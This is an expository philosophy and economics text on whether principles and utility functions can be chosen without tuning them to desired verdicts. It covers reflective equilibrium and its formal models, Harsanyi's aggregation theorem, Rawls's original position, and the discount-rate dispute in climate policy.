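When a principle conflicts with a verdict, anyone who wants to avoid overfitting has to decide which to give up. Many moral philosophers will revise either until the two agree, a state John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy, and Portmore's procedure for ranking outcomes is a version of it. Because the method openly lets conclusions shape principles, it is the main defence available to a designer who changes a utility function after seeing its verdicts.

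### From Goodman to Daniels

The method began outside ethics, when Nelson Goodman proposed it to show how we can justify rules of inference (Beisbart and Brun 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). We amend a rule if it permits an inference we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle harmless, because the agreement between rules and inferences justifies both.

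Rawls applied the idea to justice in 1971. His version has four steps:

1. Collect our considered judgments. These are the ones we make when we are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. Leave out any that we hold with little confidence.
2. Look for principles that fit these judgments, explain them and extend to new cases.
3. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, revise one of them.
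4. Repeat until they agree.

Suppose we start with three judgments about killing one person to save five, which Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, uses as an example:

- Judge: a judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- Switch: in the trolley problem, the bystander may divert the trolley to the side track.
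- Footbridge: the bystander must not push the man off the footbridge.

We might first try the principle that we should always save as many lives as possible. It implies that the judge should frame the innocent person. Most of us are more confident that this would be wrong than that the principle is true, so we reject the principle.

We might then try the principle that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. This fits our judgments about Judge and Footbridge but conflicts with our judgment about Switch. If we find the principle convincing enough, we can give up our judgment about Switch and decide that the bystander must leave the trolley alone. Judith Jarvis Thomson came to this view of the bystander in 2008.

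Rawls distinguished a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In narrow reflective equilibrium, we look for principles that match our initial judgments and make only minor corrections. In the wide version, we consider every principle we could plausibly accept, the arguments for and against each, and devices for choosing principles, such as Rawls's original position. Rawls acknowledged that nobody could finish this task, but we can get closer by comparing a few serious rival principles.

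Norman Daniels developed the wide version by adding background theories, for example about psychology or what makes someone the same person over time. He required these theories to support a principle on grounds partly independent of the judgments the principle already fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of support that fails this requirement. Suppose I judge that nobody should be very badly off, and adopt a principle of justice that says so. I then claim further support from the theories that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices and that nobody is responsible for their choices. If I believe the second theory only because I think nobody should be very badly off, I have counted one judgment twice.

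Michael DePaul thinks Daniels's requirement is unnecessary, because someone who invents background beliefs to suit their judgments isn't following the method anyway. Daniels was more worried about honest mistakes. A theory we accept for other reasons gives us a way to find out whether a principle only happens to fit the cases we have considered. DePaul's alternative is to consider more cases, but we may judge the new cases with the same bias.

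### How this differs from tuning

Reflective equilibrium, unlike tuning to a fixed verdict, leaves every verdict open to revision. Rawls called even our firmest convictions, such as the belief that racial discrimination is unjust, "provisional fixed points".

The foundation's director may therefore revise the weights because project C came last and that seemed wrong. But the director must also be willing to give up that judgment if the new weights conflict with principles or earlier grants that matter more. If no argument could have changed the director's mind about C, the director was tuning, however many principles they considered.

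This is hard to check from outside because it depends on what the director would have done. A director who seriously considered rejecting C and one who never did may publish the same function. The verdicts a director has given up are better evidence. If a director has changed the function a dozen times to protect verdicts and has never changed a verdict, we should suspect tuning.

Philosophers disagree about how easily we should give up our initial judgments. DePaul allows for something like a conversion, in which a person reads Marx or Nietzsche and abandons most of what they believed. Catherine Elgin gives initial judgments a weak presumption in their favour. She argues that we can make almost any set of beliefs coherent by ignoring whatever conflicts with it, so something has to tie the result to our initial judgments.

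### Coherent prejudice

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that being confident of a judgment doesn't make it credible. If the judgments we start with have no credibility, making them coherent gives us only a coherent fiction. R. M. Hare similarly objected in 1981 that the judgments may just be prejudices. For example, the common views about husbands and wives in Kant's time agreed with each other and with a simple principle, so someone in narrow equilibrium could keep them all.

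Peter Singer (2005) applied the objection to the trolley cases. Our ancestors faced violence at close range for a very long time, but people have been able to kill by diverting a trolley for only a century or two. Singer suggests this is why pushing the man seems so much worse than diverting the trolley. Since it doesn't matter morally how long a way of killing has existed, he concludes that such reactions shouldn't have a central place in moral theory.

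Defenders reply that wide reflective equilibrium can take all this into account. Someone with those views about wives has to consider evidence about what women can do and arguments from people who disagree. Anyone persuaded by Singer's evolutionary explanation can treat it as a background theory and discount their reaction to the footbridge case.

Singer finds this reply too easy, and calls a method that can absorb any criticism "close to vacuous". T. M. Scanlon accepts much of the charge but points out that the method does rule out deciding in advance that one class of judgments is justified on some other basis, or that another class doesn't count.

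The defenders' reply also depends on people noticing their own biases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. The wide version gives people the means to correct a prejudice, but the study's results are evidence that they often fail to.

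Another response is to require more than coherence. In *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, Baumberger and Brun require some of the judgments to have credibility of their own. This rules out a fiction that is merely coherent, but it doesn't answer Brandt's question of where that credibility comes from.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) objected that even a perfect use of the method can endorse unreasonable starting points. If someone calm and well informed is confident that we are morally required to kill people at random, that belief counts as a considered judgment by Rawls's definition. Kelly and McGrath discuss a stricter rule that admits only justified judgments, but most defenders of the method reject it because we are supposed to learn through reflection which judgments are justified.

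Rawls's own filter, which discards judgments held with little confidence, can make matters worse. A committed extremist might feel some sympathy for equality but be unsure about it. The filter would then discard the judgments most likely to change the extremist's mind.

Scanlon replies that we don't have to regard a person's conclusions as justified just because the person searched conscientiously for equilibrium. We can compare their steps with ours and look for where one of us went wrong. Carl Knight adds that a scientist with an unshakable belief in creationism could also follow scientific procedure and reach unreasonable findings. These points are fair, but they imply that reaching equilibrium isn't enough to justify a view. The justification for a utility function in equilibrium with someone's judgments still depends on those judgments being reasonable.

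### A formula for equilibrium

Much of this dispute is about how strongly we should hold our starting judgments. Informal accounts leave that strength vague, but Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model that represents it as a number.

A topic in the model is a fixed list of sentences with logical connections between them. A person accepts some of the sentences, rejects others, and may have no view on the rest. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as its principles. The model scores each combination of judgments and theory on three measures:

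- Account is how well the theory matches the person's current judgments. Count 1 for each judgment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and 0.3 for each thing it implies on which the person has no view. Divide the total by the number of sentences on the list.
- Systematicity is how much the theory covers with few principles. Take the number of principles minus one, and divide it by the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves.
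- Faithfulness is how closely the person has kept to their starting judgments. Count 1 for each starting judgment that they have dropped or reversed, and divide by the number of sentences. New judgments cost nothing.

In each case we square the result and subtract it from 1, so a perfect score is 1. The overall score is a weighted sum:

Z = a · account + s · systematicity + f · faithfulness

The weights a, s and f are nonnegative and add up to 1. The formula has the same form as the foundation's weighted sum for health and schooling, but it ranks states of opinion instead of projects.

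The simulation starts with a set of judgments and finds the theory that gives the highest Z. It then holds that theory fixed and finds the judgments that give the highest Z. It repeats these two steps until the theory and the judgments stop changing.

Freivogel runs the model on our trolley judgments with weights of 0.55 on account, 0.35 on systematicity and 0.10 on faithfulness. The four sentences are Judge, Switch, Footbridge and the principle that we must let the five die. In the first step, the principle contradicts Switch and we have no view yet on the principle itself, so its account score is 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894, and Z is 0.942. Adopting Judge, Switch and Footbridge as three separate principles would match our judgments better but be less systematic. Z would be only 0.909, so the simulation chooses the single principle.

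In the second step, we could accept the principle and keep Switch, which gives a Z of 0.966. Reversing Switch gives 0.994, so the simulation reverses it. No further change improves the score, so the process ends with the judgment revised to fit the principle.

### Where the simulations end up

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops. No step can lower the score Z, and there are only finitely many combinations of judgments and theory. But the process may stop below the highest score, because each step changes only the theory or only the judgments. In 500 runs with random starting judgments, 95% ended at the highest score. When they varied the weights at random instead, 88% did.

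Some outcomes depend on chance. In one example, two incompatible principles each account for three of the five starting judgments. The simulation picks between equally good theories at random, so the person could end up with either principle.

Freivogel tested convergence with 26,000 simulations, each using seven sentences and random logical connections. About half reached at least one full equilibrium, in which Z is as high as possible and the judgments are exactly what the theory implies. Of these, 77% had only one. Freivogel then compared pairs of simulated people who started with different judgments on the same topic and each had a single equilibrium. Only 27% of the pairs reached the same one.

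Agreement was higher by a looser standard, which requires only that a pair could combine their judgments without contradiction. The share of pairs who met it rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after. Part of this rise may come from people removing contradictions among their own judgments, since someone who contradicts themselves can't be consistent with anybody else.

Freivogel also tried every possible set of starting judgments on each of 30 topics. On a typical topic, about 870 starting sets led to full equilibria, but only 22 of these equilibria were different. Reflection therefore rules out most overall positions but not particular verdicts, since on all 30 topics every sentence appeared in some equilibrium and its negation in another. A designer who wants a certain verdict could get it by claiming starting judgments that lead to it.

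Freivogel answers that "anything goes" almost never holds for one person. Only 8 of 30,879 individual simulations led to equilibria that between them contained every sentence and its negation. But that test is very demanding, because someone could reach opposite verdicts on the one question they care about without satisfying it. Freivogel also suggests that people who discover they have reached opposite equilibria have a reason to keep revising. The model leaves out this reason because its agents never meet.

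In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a different model, in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but still found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. None of these percentages is a forecast for real people, whose beliefs aren't connected at random. Freivogel notes that Tanja Rechnitzer's application of the method to a precautionary principle involves more than a hundred elements, far too many for this kind of simulation.

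### Tuning the weights

The amount of agreement also depends on the weights. Freivogel chose the main setting by searching for weights that often led to full equilibria, and reports results for four others. Three of the five settings show the pattern:

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Pairs reaching the same equilibrium | Typical number of equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 16 |
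| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 22 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 55 |

Someone who wants to show that reflection leads people to agree can therefore choose a high weight for systematicity, and a sceptic can choose a low one.

The weights can also decide a moral question. With the weights in the last row, the trolley simulation adopts Judge, Switch and Footbridge as three separate principles and rejects the principle that we must let the five die. We can see why by comparing this result with the earlier one:

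| Final state | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z with 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Z with 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One principle, Switch reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.994 | 0.9725 |
| Three principles, Switch kept | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9125 | 0.975 |

Each state is a full equilibrium under the weights that favour it. Keeping the Switch judgment scores higher than reversing it whenever faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. A person who wants the bystander to be allowed to divert the trolley can therefore choose suitable weights, run the simulation honestly, and report that the verdict survived reflection.

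The extreme settings correspond to the objections we started with. If faithfulness gets all the weight, a person keeps every initial judgment, including prejudices. If it gets none, any single principle earns a perfect score as long as the person accepts exactly what it implies, which is Brandt's coherent fiction. A reasonable weight must lie in between, but the model doesn't determine where.

Beisbart and colleagues discuss several ways to set the weights. Each person could choose their own, but then we could explain almost any change of mind by fitting the weights to it, and the method would give little advice. We could instead choose weights that make the model behave as defenders of reflective equilibrium expect. This is also tuning, but to the method's general behaviour rather than to a moral verdict. Freivogel's search at least used random sentences with no moral content, so nobody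 could have aimed it at a conclusion about trolleys. But the search doesn't show that 0.10 is the right weight for faithfulness, because weights that often lead to equilibrium needn't lead to true or reasonable judgments.

We can instead check whether a verdict holds across a range of weights. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several settings of the weights have the same highest-scoring states, all the settings between them do too. So to show that a verdict holds throughout a triangle of settings, we only need to check that its three corners have the same highest-scoring states. The verdict on Switch does not hold across any range that includes both of the settings we tried.

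The form of the measures matters as well. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared four versions of the model. They note in the introduction that nothing motivates squaring the results, and two of their versions leave it out. Without squaring, keeping Switch in our example would beat reversing it once faithfulness had twice the weight of systematicity, instead of four times. After trying 36 weightings, they concluded that the models' behaviour depends too much on the set-up to say which version performs best overall.

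A designer who couldn't change the weights or the form could still change the list of sentences. Suppose we add the principle that people may divert an existing threat but may not create a new one, and take it to imply Judge, Switch and Footbridge. This one principle accounts for all three starting judgments, so we can keep them and get a Z of exactly 1 whatever the weights are.

That is a serious principle, which someone might accept for other reasons. But we would get the same score by adding "never kill one person to save five, except by diverting a trolley". Each counts as one principle because the model doesn't represent the internal structure of sentences. Beisbart and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest keeping complicated principles off the list. But someone then has to decide, before the simulation starts, which principles are too complicated, and that person may already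 know which verdict each principle would protect.

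## Deriving the function from axioms or a fair choice

Another remedy is to agree on general conditions before looking at verdicts, and then accept whatever follows. This is the opposite of revising principles and judgments together, which lets people see at every step which verdicts are at stake. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) derived a utility function for whole societies from axioms of rational choice. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) derived principles of justice from a choice people make without knowing who they are.

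Economists had lost faith in adding up people's happiness, and Abram Bergson had recommended replacing the sum with a function "of a form freely chosen" according to one's own values. Harsanyi objected to this freedom, which makes tuning possible, and proved that three premises leave much less choice.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi wrote about preferences, but we can state the premises in terms of what is good for people:

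- Rational individuals: for each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- A rational social ranking: the ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall meets the same conditions.
- Unanimity: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

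It follows that the overall utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of individual utilities. In the form that Mongin (1994) gives, with n people, this is:

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Each u is one person's utility, each a is that person's weight, and b is a constant that cancels out of every comparison. Harsanyi's 1955 unanimity premise was weaker than the one above, requiring only that two lotteries be equally good overall if they are equally good for each person. This allows zero or negative weights, so the function could ignore someone or treat their gains as losses. The stronger premise makes every weight positive.

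*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) shows where the sum comes from. Suppose there are only two people, Ann and Bob. Each has a utility scale that runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. The overall scale runs from 0, when both have their worst, to 1, when both have their best. Let w be the overall utility when Ann has her best and Bob his worst, and v the overall utility when Bob has his best and Ann her worst.

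1. Suppose Ann is at 0.6 and Bob has his worst. For Ann, this is exactly as good as a 60% chance of her best and a 40% chance of her worst. Bob has his worst either way. By unanimity the outcome and the lottery are equally good overall, so the outcome is worth 0.6w.
2. By the same reasoning, the outcome with Bob at 0.5 and Ann at her worst is worth 0.5v.
3. Now compare two coin tosses. With shared luck, heads puts Ann at 0.6 and Bob at 0.5, and tails gives both their worst. With split luck, heads puts Ann at 0.6 and gives Bob his worst, and tails puts Bob at 0.5 and gives Ann her worst. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so by unanimity the tosses are equally good overall.
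4. Let x be the overall utility of having Ann at 0.6 and Bob at 0.5. Shared luck is worth x/2, and split luck is worth (0.6w + 0.5v)/2. Therefore x = 0.6w + 0.5v.

People who value equality for its own sake may object to the third step, because split luck always leaves one person doing badly while the other does well, whereas under shared luck both do well or both do badly. Greaves (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, mentions this as a principled reason to reject unanimity for lotteries. She also reports an objection from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who think we should defer to people's tastes but not to their beliefs about facts. For example, Ann and Bob may both favour a bet because each is sure of winning.

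The premises do rule out some functions. The foundation's director could maximize the expected value of a project's lower score without violating any of the four axioms. But if the two scores are the utilities of two people, this violates unanimity. Suppose we can give Ann and Bob 4 each, or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 9 and which gets 0. The toss is better for both, since each has an expected utility of 4.5. But the lower score is 0 however the coin lands, so the director would give them 4 each.

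### The weights

In our example w and v add up to 1, because x has to be 1 when Ann and Bob both have their best outcomes. This leaves one number to choose, like the weight on health in the foundation's function. If only one of them can have their best outcome while the other has their worst, a designer who wants to favor Ann can set w at 0.6.

We can't avoid this choice by insisting on an unweighted sum. The units of each person's scale are arbitrary, so if we run Ann's scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, her weight falls to a tenth. We can make every weight equal to 1 by choosing suitable units, but this only hides the original weights in the units. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

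A further premise can fix the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add an impartiality principle, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Mongin (2010) gets a symmetric formula from a similar condition, anonymity. Everyone's utility then has the same scale and weight. But we can apply such a condition only if we already know when Ann is as well off as Bob, and someone who wants to favour Ann can claim that she suffers more from the same hardship.

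Philosophers disagree about how the theorem relates to such comparisons. John Broome thought it presupposed them, and Richard Jeffrey thought we could derive them from a social ranking that we judge to be fair. Jacob Nebel has more recently argued that both are wrong. Harsanyi himself thought that anyone who accepts the premises has to act as if they were comparing people, whether or not they know how. In the example of Ann and Bob, w came from a judgment about how good it is overall for Ann to have her best while Bob has his worst. Whoever makes that judgment is in effect deciding how much Ann's utility counts relative to Bob's.

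### Which numbers to add

Suppose we have agreed on a common scale for measuring Ann's and Bob's well-being. One policy gives Ann 9 and Bob 0, and another gives them 4 each. Utilitarians prefer the unequal policy because its total well-being is 9 rather than 8.

Under Harsanyi's theorem, we add utilities derived from people's rankings of gambles. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the premises don't guarantee that these utilities equal well-being, and John Weymark later developed the objection formally. A person's utility might instead be the square root of their well-being. The unequal policy then scores 3 + 0 = 3 and the equal one 2 + 2 = 4, so the equal policy is better. All three premises hold whether utility equals well-being or its square root. Adding square roots is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

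A designer can therefore determine which policy ranks higher by choosing the utility function. If utility is well-being raised to some power, the unequal policy ranks higher when the power is above about 0.855, and the equal policy does when it is below.

But this choice also commits the designer to a view about risk. Suppose a patient with a well-being of 4 could have an operation with an even chance of raising it to 9 or reducing it to 0. If utility equals well-being, the operation has an expected utility of 4.5, so the patient should have it. If utility is the square root of well-being, the operation has an expected utility of 1.5 and declining it has a utility of 2, so the patient should decline. In general, the operation is better for the patient if the average of u(9) and u(0) is more than u(4). The unequal policy is better overall if u(9) + u(0) is more than 2u(4), which is the same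 condition. So anyone who accepts the premises and impartiality and recommends the operation must also prefer the unequal policy.

### Replies to Sen and Weymark

One way to complete Harsanyi's argument is to show that people should be neutral about risks to their well-being. According to this view, known as Bernoulli's hypothesis, one prospect is better for someone than another exactly when its expected well-being is higher. Utility and well-being then differ at most in their units and zero point. Broome points out that the hypothesis is implausible at first sight, because it implies that a coin toss between a well-being of 9 and 0 is as good for someone as a certain 4.5.

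Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for risk neutrality. If impartiality is added, the theorem requires everyone to have the same utility function, and so the same attitude to risk. If everyone has to share one attitude, neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. This is some reason to pick neutrality over any particular degree of caution, but they admit it is incredible that everyone must share an attitude at all. A critic could take that as a reason to reject one of the premises.

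Sen said his views about people's welfare came from introspection, not from anyone's choices between gambles. Harsanyi didn't accept that welfare was separate from the utilities derived from those choices. He later accused Sen of a "camouflage operation" because Sen would let us rank policies by adding these utilities but wouldn't let us call them welfare.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that earlier utilitarians had never settled what it means for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. She compares this to calling one box twice the size of another, which could mean twice the length, face area or volume. If "well-being" had no definite scale, Harsanyi was free to supply one, and Sen was asking him to prove something about an undefined quantity.

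Two ways of measuring the same lives can disagree about which distribution has more total well-being. Suppose that for Ann and for Bob, one year of an excellent life is worth 2.25 years of a middling life, and a bleak life is worth nothing. If well-being adds up over time, the excellent, middling and bleak lives score 9, 4 and 0. Suppose also that a middling life is exactly as good for them as a two-thirds chance of an excellent life and a one-third chance of a bleak one. On a scale based on these gambles, the lives score 3, 2 and 0. Giving one person an excellent life and the other a bleak one has a higher total than two middling lives on the time scale, by 9 to 8, but a lower total on the gamble scale, by 3 to 4.

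We could also count the smallest changes in pleasure that a person can notice, which gives more weight to sensitive people. Or we could ask how many people would have to receive a small benefit to match one person's large benefit, but this already assumes that well-being adds up across people. If Greaves is right, nobody can accuse Harsanyi of choosing the wrong scale. But someone still has to choose one, and that person may know which policy it favours.

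Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) begin with a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes. They assume we can extend it to lotteries in a way that meets the theorem's conditions, and conclude that the theorem's sum is a weighted version of the utilitarian one. The argument connects utility with well-being, but it won't persuade a prioritarian. Someone who began by ranking outcomes by the sum of the square roots of well-being could make the same assumption and get that sum back.

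Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, defines a person's welfare as the function whose expected value we ought to maximize when a decision affects only that person. This makes welfare and utility the same by definition, but we have to decide what we ought to do for each person before we know their welfare. Hammond accepts that whether happiness or personal taste matters becomes an ethical question, and treats comparisons between people as ethical preferences, such as a preference for healthy people over sick ones. A designer who has to add up utilities can therefore still change the total by making different ethical judgments about what counts as utility.

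Leaving lotteries out doesn't help either. Harsanyi also used a theorem by Marcus Fleming that needs no probabilities. Its main premise is that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, which is better doesn't depend on how anyone else is doing. The theorem again produces a sum, but the sum of the square roots of well-being satisfies the premise just as the sum of well-being does. And because the theorem doesn't involve gambles, we can no longer use people's attitudes to risk to choose between the two.

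### Choosing without knowing who you are

Harsanyi first published another argument for adding utilities in 1953. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of taking each person's place and tastes. The observer is rational in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense and, when imagining being Ann, ranks prospects as Ann would. Harsanyi argued that one society is better than another if this observer would prefer it. The observer prefers the society with the higher average utility, once everyone's utility is on the observer's scale. For a fixed population, this gives the same ranking as the sum.

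Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing who they are. In his "original position", people choose the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but they don't know their own class, talents, idea of a good life or attitude to risk, or how rich their society is. Each wants to do as well as possible and takes no interest in how the others do. Rawls argued that they would reject utilitarianism, because nobody would agree to a lasting loss for themselves just to increase total welfare.

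Rawls's parties can't use probabilities, and they follow a rule known as maximin, which picks the option with the best worst outcome. We can compare the two approaches on the same two policies:

| Rule | (9, 0) | (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility, where utility equals well-being | 4.5 | 4 | (9, 0) |
| Average utility, where utility is the square root | 1.5 | 2 | (4, 4) |
| Maximin | 0 | 4 | (4, 4) |

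This simplifies Rawls, whose principles protect basic liberties first and then apply to goods such as wealth and authority rather than to well-being. But it shows how much the choice depends on the rule used to make it. Harsanyi's observer can be very cautious and still not follow maximin, which ranks (4, 4) above even (100, 3.9).

For choosers who do use probabilities, the choice also depends on whether they have an equal chance of being each person or of belonging to each class. Suppose the numbers are for two classes, and only a third of the population belongs to the class that would get 9. Someone with an equal chance of being any person expects 3 from the unequal policy and chooses the equal one, while someone with an equal chance of belonging to either class expects 4.5 and chooses the unequal one. This matters because Rawls's parties consider the positions of typical members of social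 classes, whereas Harsanyi's observer considers individuals.

### The charge of rigging

The veil is meant to prevent tuning. Rawls points out that a man who knew he was rich might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, while if he knew he was poor he would probably propose the opposite. Behind the veil, he can't tailor principles to his own case. But the philosopher describing the original position isn't behind the veil and can see which principles each description would produce.

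Rawls himself writes that "we want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution." This is partly a point about fairness, because he adds that knowledge of particular facts would let arbitrary circumstances bias the result. But early in the book he also describes the original position as "characterized so as to lead to a certain conception of justice". He grants that it has indefinitely many variations, each with its own results, although he thinks few are of philosophical interest.

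R. M. Hare, then Britain's leading moral philosopher, attacked Rawls's book in a two-part review in 1973. In *John Rawls and R. M. Hare*, Kuklick (2022) calls the review "impassioned and irate". Hare accused Rawls of smuggling in assumptions by describing them as natural or reasonable. Milton Fisk and Michael Teitelman went further and argued that the derivation was circular. In their view, Rawls reached the values of liberal capitalist democracy because he had built an individualistic picture of human nature into the people making the choice.

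Rawls defends each condition as plausible by itself, and he wants them all weak enough for people who disagree about justice to accept. He then works "from both ends" towards reflective equilibrium, so he can revise the desired solution as well as the conditions. He argues that an agreement nobody ever made still matters because it only draws out the consequences of conditions we already accept, or could come to accept on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* similarly says that the moral content of the argument lies in the limits on what the choosers know.

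This is a good defence of some conditions but not all. Someone who doubts Rawls's conclusions can still see why a person's wealth shouldn't influence their choice of principles. But Harsanyi's observer doesn't know their wealth either, so this condition can't decide between (9, 0) and (4, 4). The verdict depends on the ban on probabilities and the use of maximin, which have weaker support. Rawls thought that using probabilities would mean treating possibilities as equally likely merely because we know nothing about them. Harsanyi can reply that the observer's equal chances are a way of giving everyone equal consideration, which Rawls also wants to do, rather than a guess about the facts.

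Rawls's treatment of future generations shows how an adjustment can have better or worse support. The parties know they all belong to the same generation, although they don't know which, so they could agree to save nothing for their successors. Rawls writes that the veil then "fails to secure the desired result", and considers two changes. The first is to assume that the parties are heads of families who care about their descendants, and the second is to require them to choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

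Both changes are post hoc, but the requirement about earlier generations looks much less ad hoc. It extends the idea behind the veil, that nobody should gain from an accident of birth, to when someone is born. The assumption about families is harder to defend. Rawls makes the parties indifferent to each other because he doesn't want a theory of justice to depend on strong natural affection, and this assumption brings some of that affection back. He does refuse the easiest solution, giving the parties a duty to their descendants from the start, because he wants to derive such duties from other conditions.

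Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, raises a different problem for any argument from self-interest behind a veil. People outside the veil know who they are, so someone who would get 9 under the unequal policy has no selfish reason to care what they would choose if they might get 0. Baron would appeal to altruism instead, because a perfectly altruistic person would choose the same rule even knowing who they are.

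Baron also tries to keep moral views from shaping the result by asking which norms we would endorse if we had only our nonmoral goals, including our concern for other people. Baron argues that we would endorse norms that satisfy everyone's goals as well as possible, which is a form of consequentialism. But this starting point isn't neutral, because someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve punishment even if it deters nobody has to give up that belief before comparing it with anything. Baron accepts this and asks such people for a reason that doesn't assume their moral view. They can ask in return why only nonmoral goals should count as reasons.

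### What we gain by moving the choice

Axioms remove some of the freedom to tune a function, but they move most of it to an earlier step. Suppose a minister wants the equal policy to win. Harsanyi's premises rule out adding a bonus for equality to the sum of utilities. But the minister could still argue that utility is the square root of well-being, or give Bob more than 1.25 times Ann's weight. The minister could also reject unanimity for lotteries, or describe a fair choice in which people follow maximin.

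The advantage is that each of these choices has consequences in other cases, and people can assess them without having any view about the two policies:

- If utility is the square root of well-being, the patient should refuse the operation.
- If Bob has 1.3 times Ann's weight, it is better to give Bob 7 than to give Ann 8.
- If the minister rejects unanimity so as to keep the bonus for equality, the government may have to turn down a lottery that is better for everyone.
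- If people follow maximin, (4, 4) is better than (100, 3.9).

A minister who would recommend the operation needs another reason to prefer the equal policy, while one who has long advised patients against such gambles has some independent support for the square root. A bonus that applies only to the policy the minister wants can't be tested against anything else.

Proving a result doesn't settle whether we should accept it, because we can also use the proof to argue against its premises. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which is about designing an AI to act on humanity's combined values, argues that the axioms are so basic that we should give up the intuition that equality deserves its own term. An egalitarian who is more confident about equality can instead reject unanimity for lotteries. The theorem shows that they can't keep both, so they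 have to weigh one judgment against the other. Several impossibility theorems in population ethics force the same kind of decision.

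## Two disputed parameters in public policy and population ethics

Like the minister, economists who study climate policy have to decide how much weight to give different people's gains and losses, in this case those of people alive today and people who will live a century from now. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions costs money soon and prevents damage much later. How much to spend therefore depends heavily on the discount rate, which determines how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed.

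### The Ramsey rule

Many economists set the discount rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who studied how much a nation should save:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which we discount welfare simply because it lies in the future. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2 it is worth a quarter as much. The formula therefore discounts future money both because we may care less about later welfare and because later people will probably be richer.

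The *Stern Review* (2006), which the British government commissioned from the economist Nicholas Stern, set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, so r was 1.4%. William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, set them at about 1.5%, 2 and 2%, so r was 5.5%. A dollar of damage in a hundred years counts as about 25 cents today at Stern's rate and half a cent at Nordhaus's. Stern called for immediate deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus favoured small cuts at first and larger ones later.

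Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's parameters to see how much the results change. John Q (2006), in *Sensitivity analysis*, concluded that the crucial parameter in the *Stern Review* is pure time preference. We can check this with a simple calculation from Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*. Suppose we can spend 1% of GDP now to prevent damage worth 5% of GDP in a century. GDP will have grown by then, so each dollar we spend buys benefits with a present value of:

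5 × ((1 + g) / (1 + r))¹⁰⁰

The spending is worthwhile if the result is more than 1. The table starts with Stern's values, changes one parameter at a time to Nordhaus's, and then combines the changes.

| δ | η | g | r | Value of $1 in a century | Benefit per $1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 25 cents | 4.5 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 6.3 cents | 1.15 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 7.0 cents | 1.27 |
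| 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | 12.5 cents | 4.5 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | 1.8 cents | 0.33 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.5 cents | 0.17 |

Pure time preference matters slightly more than the elasticity here. Changing either one alone does not reverse the verdict, but changing both does. An analyst who changed only one parameter at a time could truthfully report that the spending passed every test, even though it fails with Nordhaus's values.

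If η is 1, faster growth does not change the conclusion, because it raises the discount rate but also makes the economy larger, and with it the damage we would prevent. Weitzman calls the combination of a low δ and an η of 1 "stacking the deck". The *Stern Review* tested other values in a postscript, but Weitzman considers the attempt halfhearted and thinks the results show nearly the opposite of the robustness the *Review* suggests.

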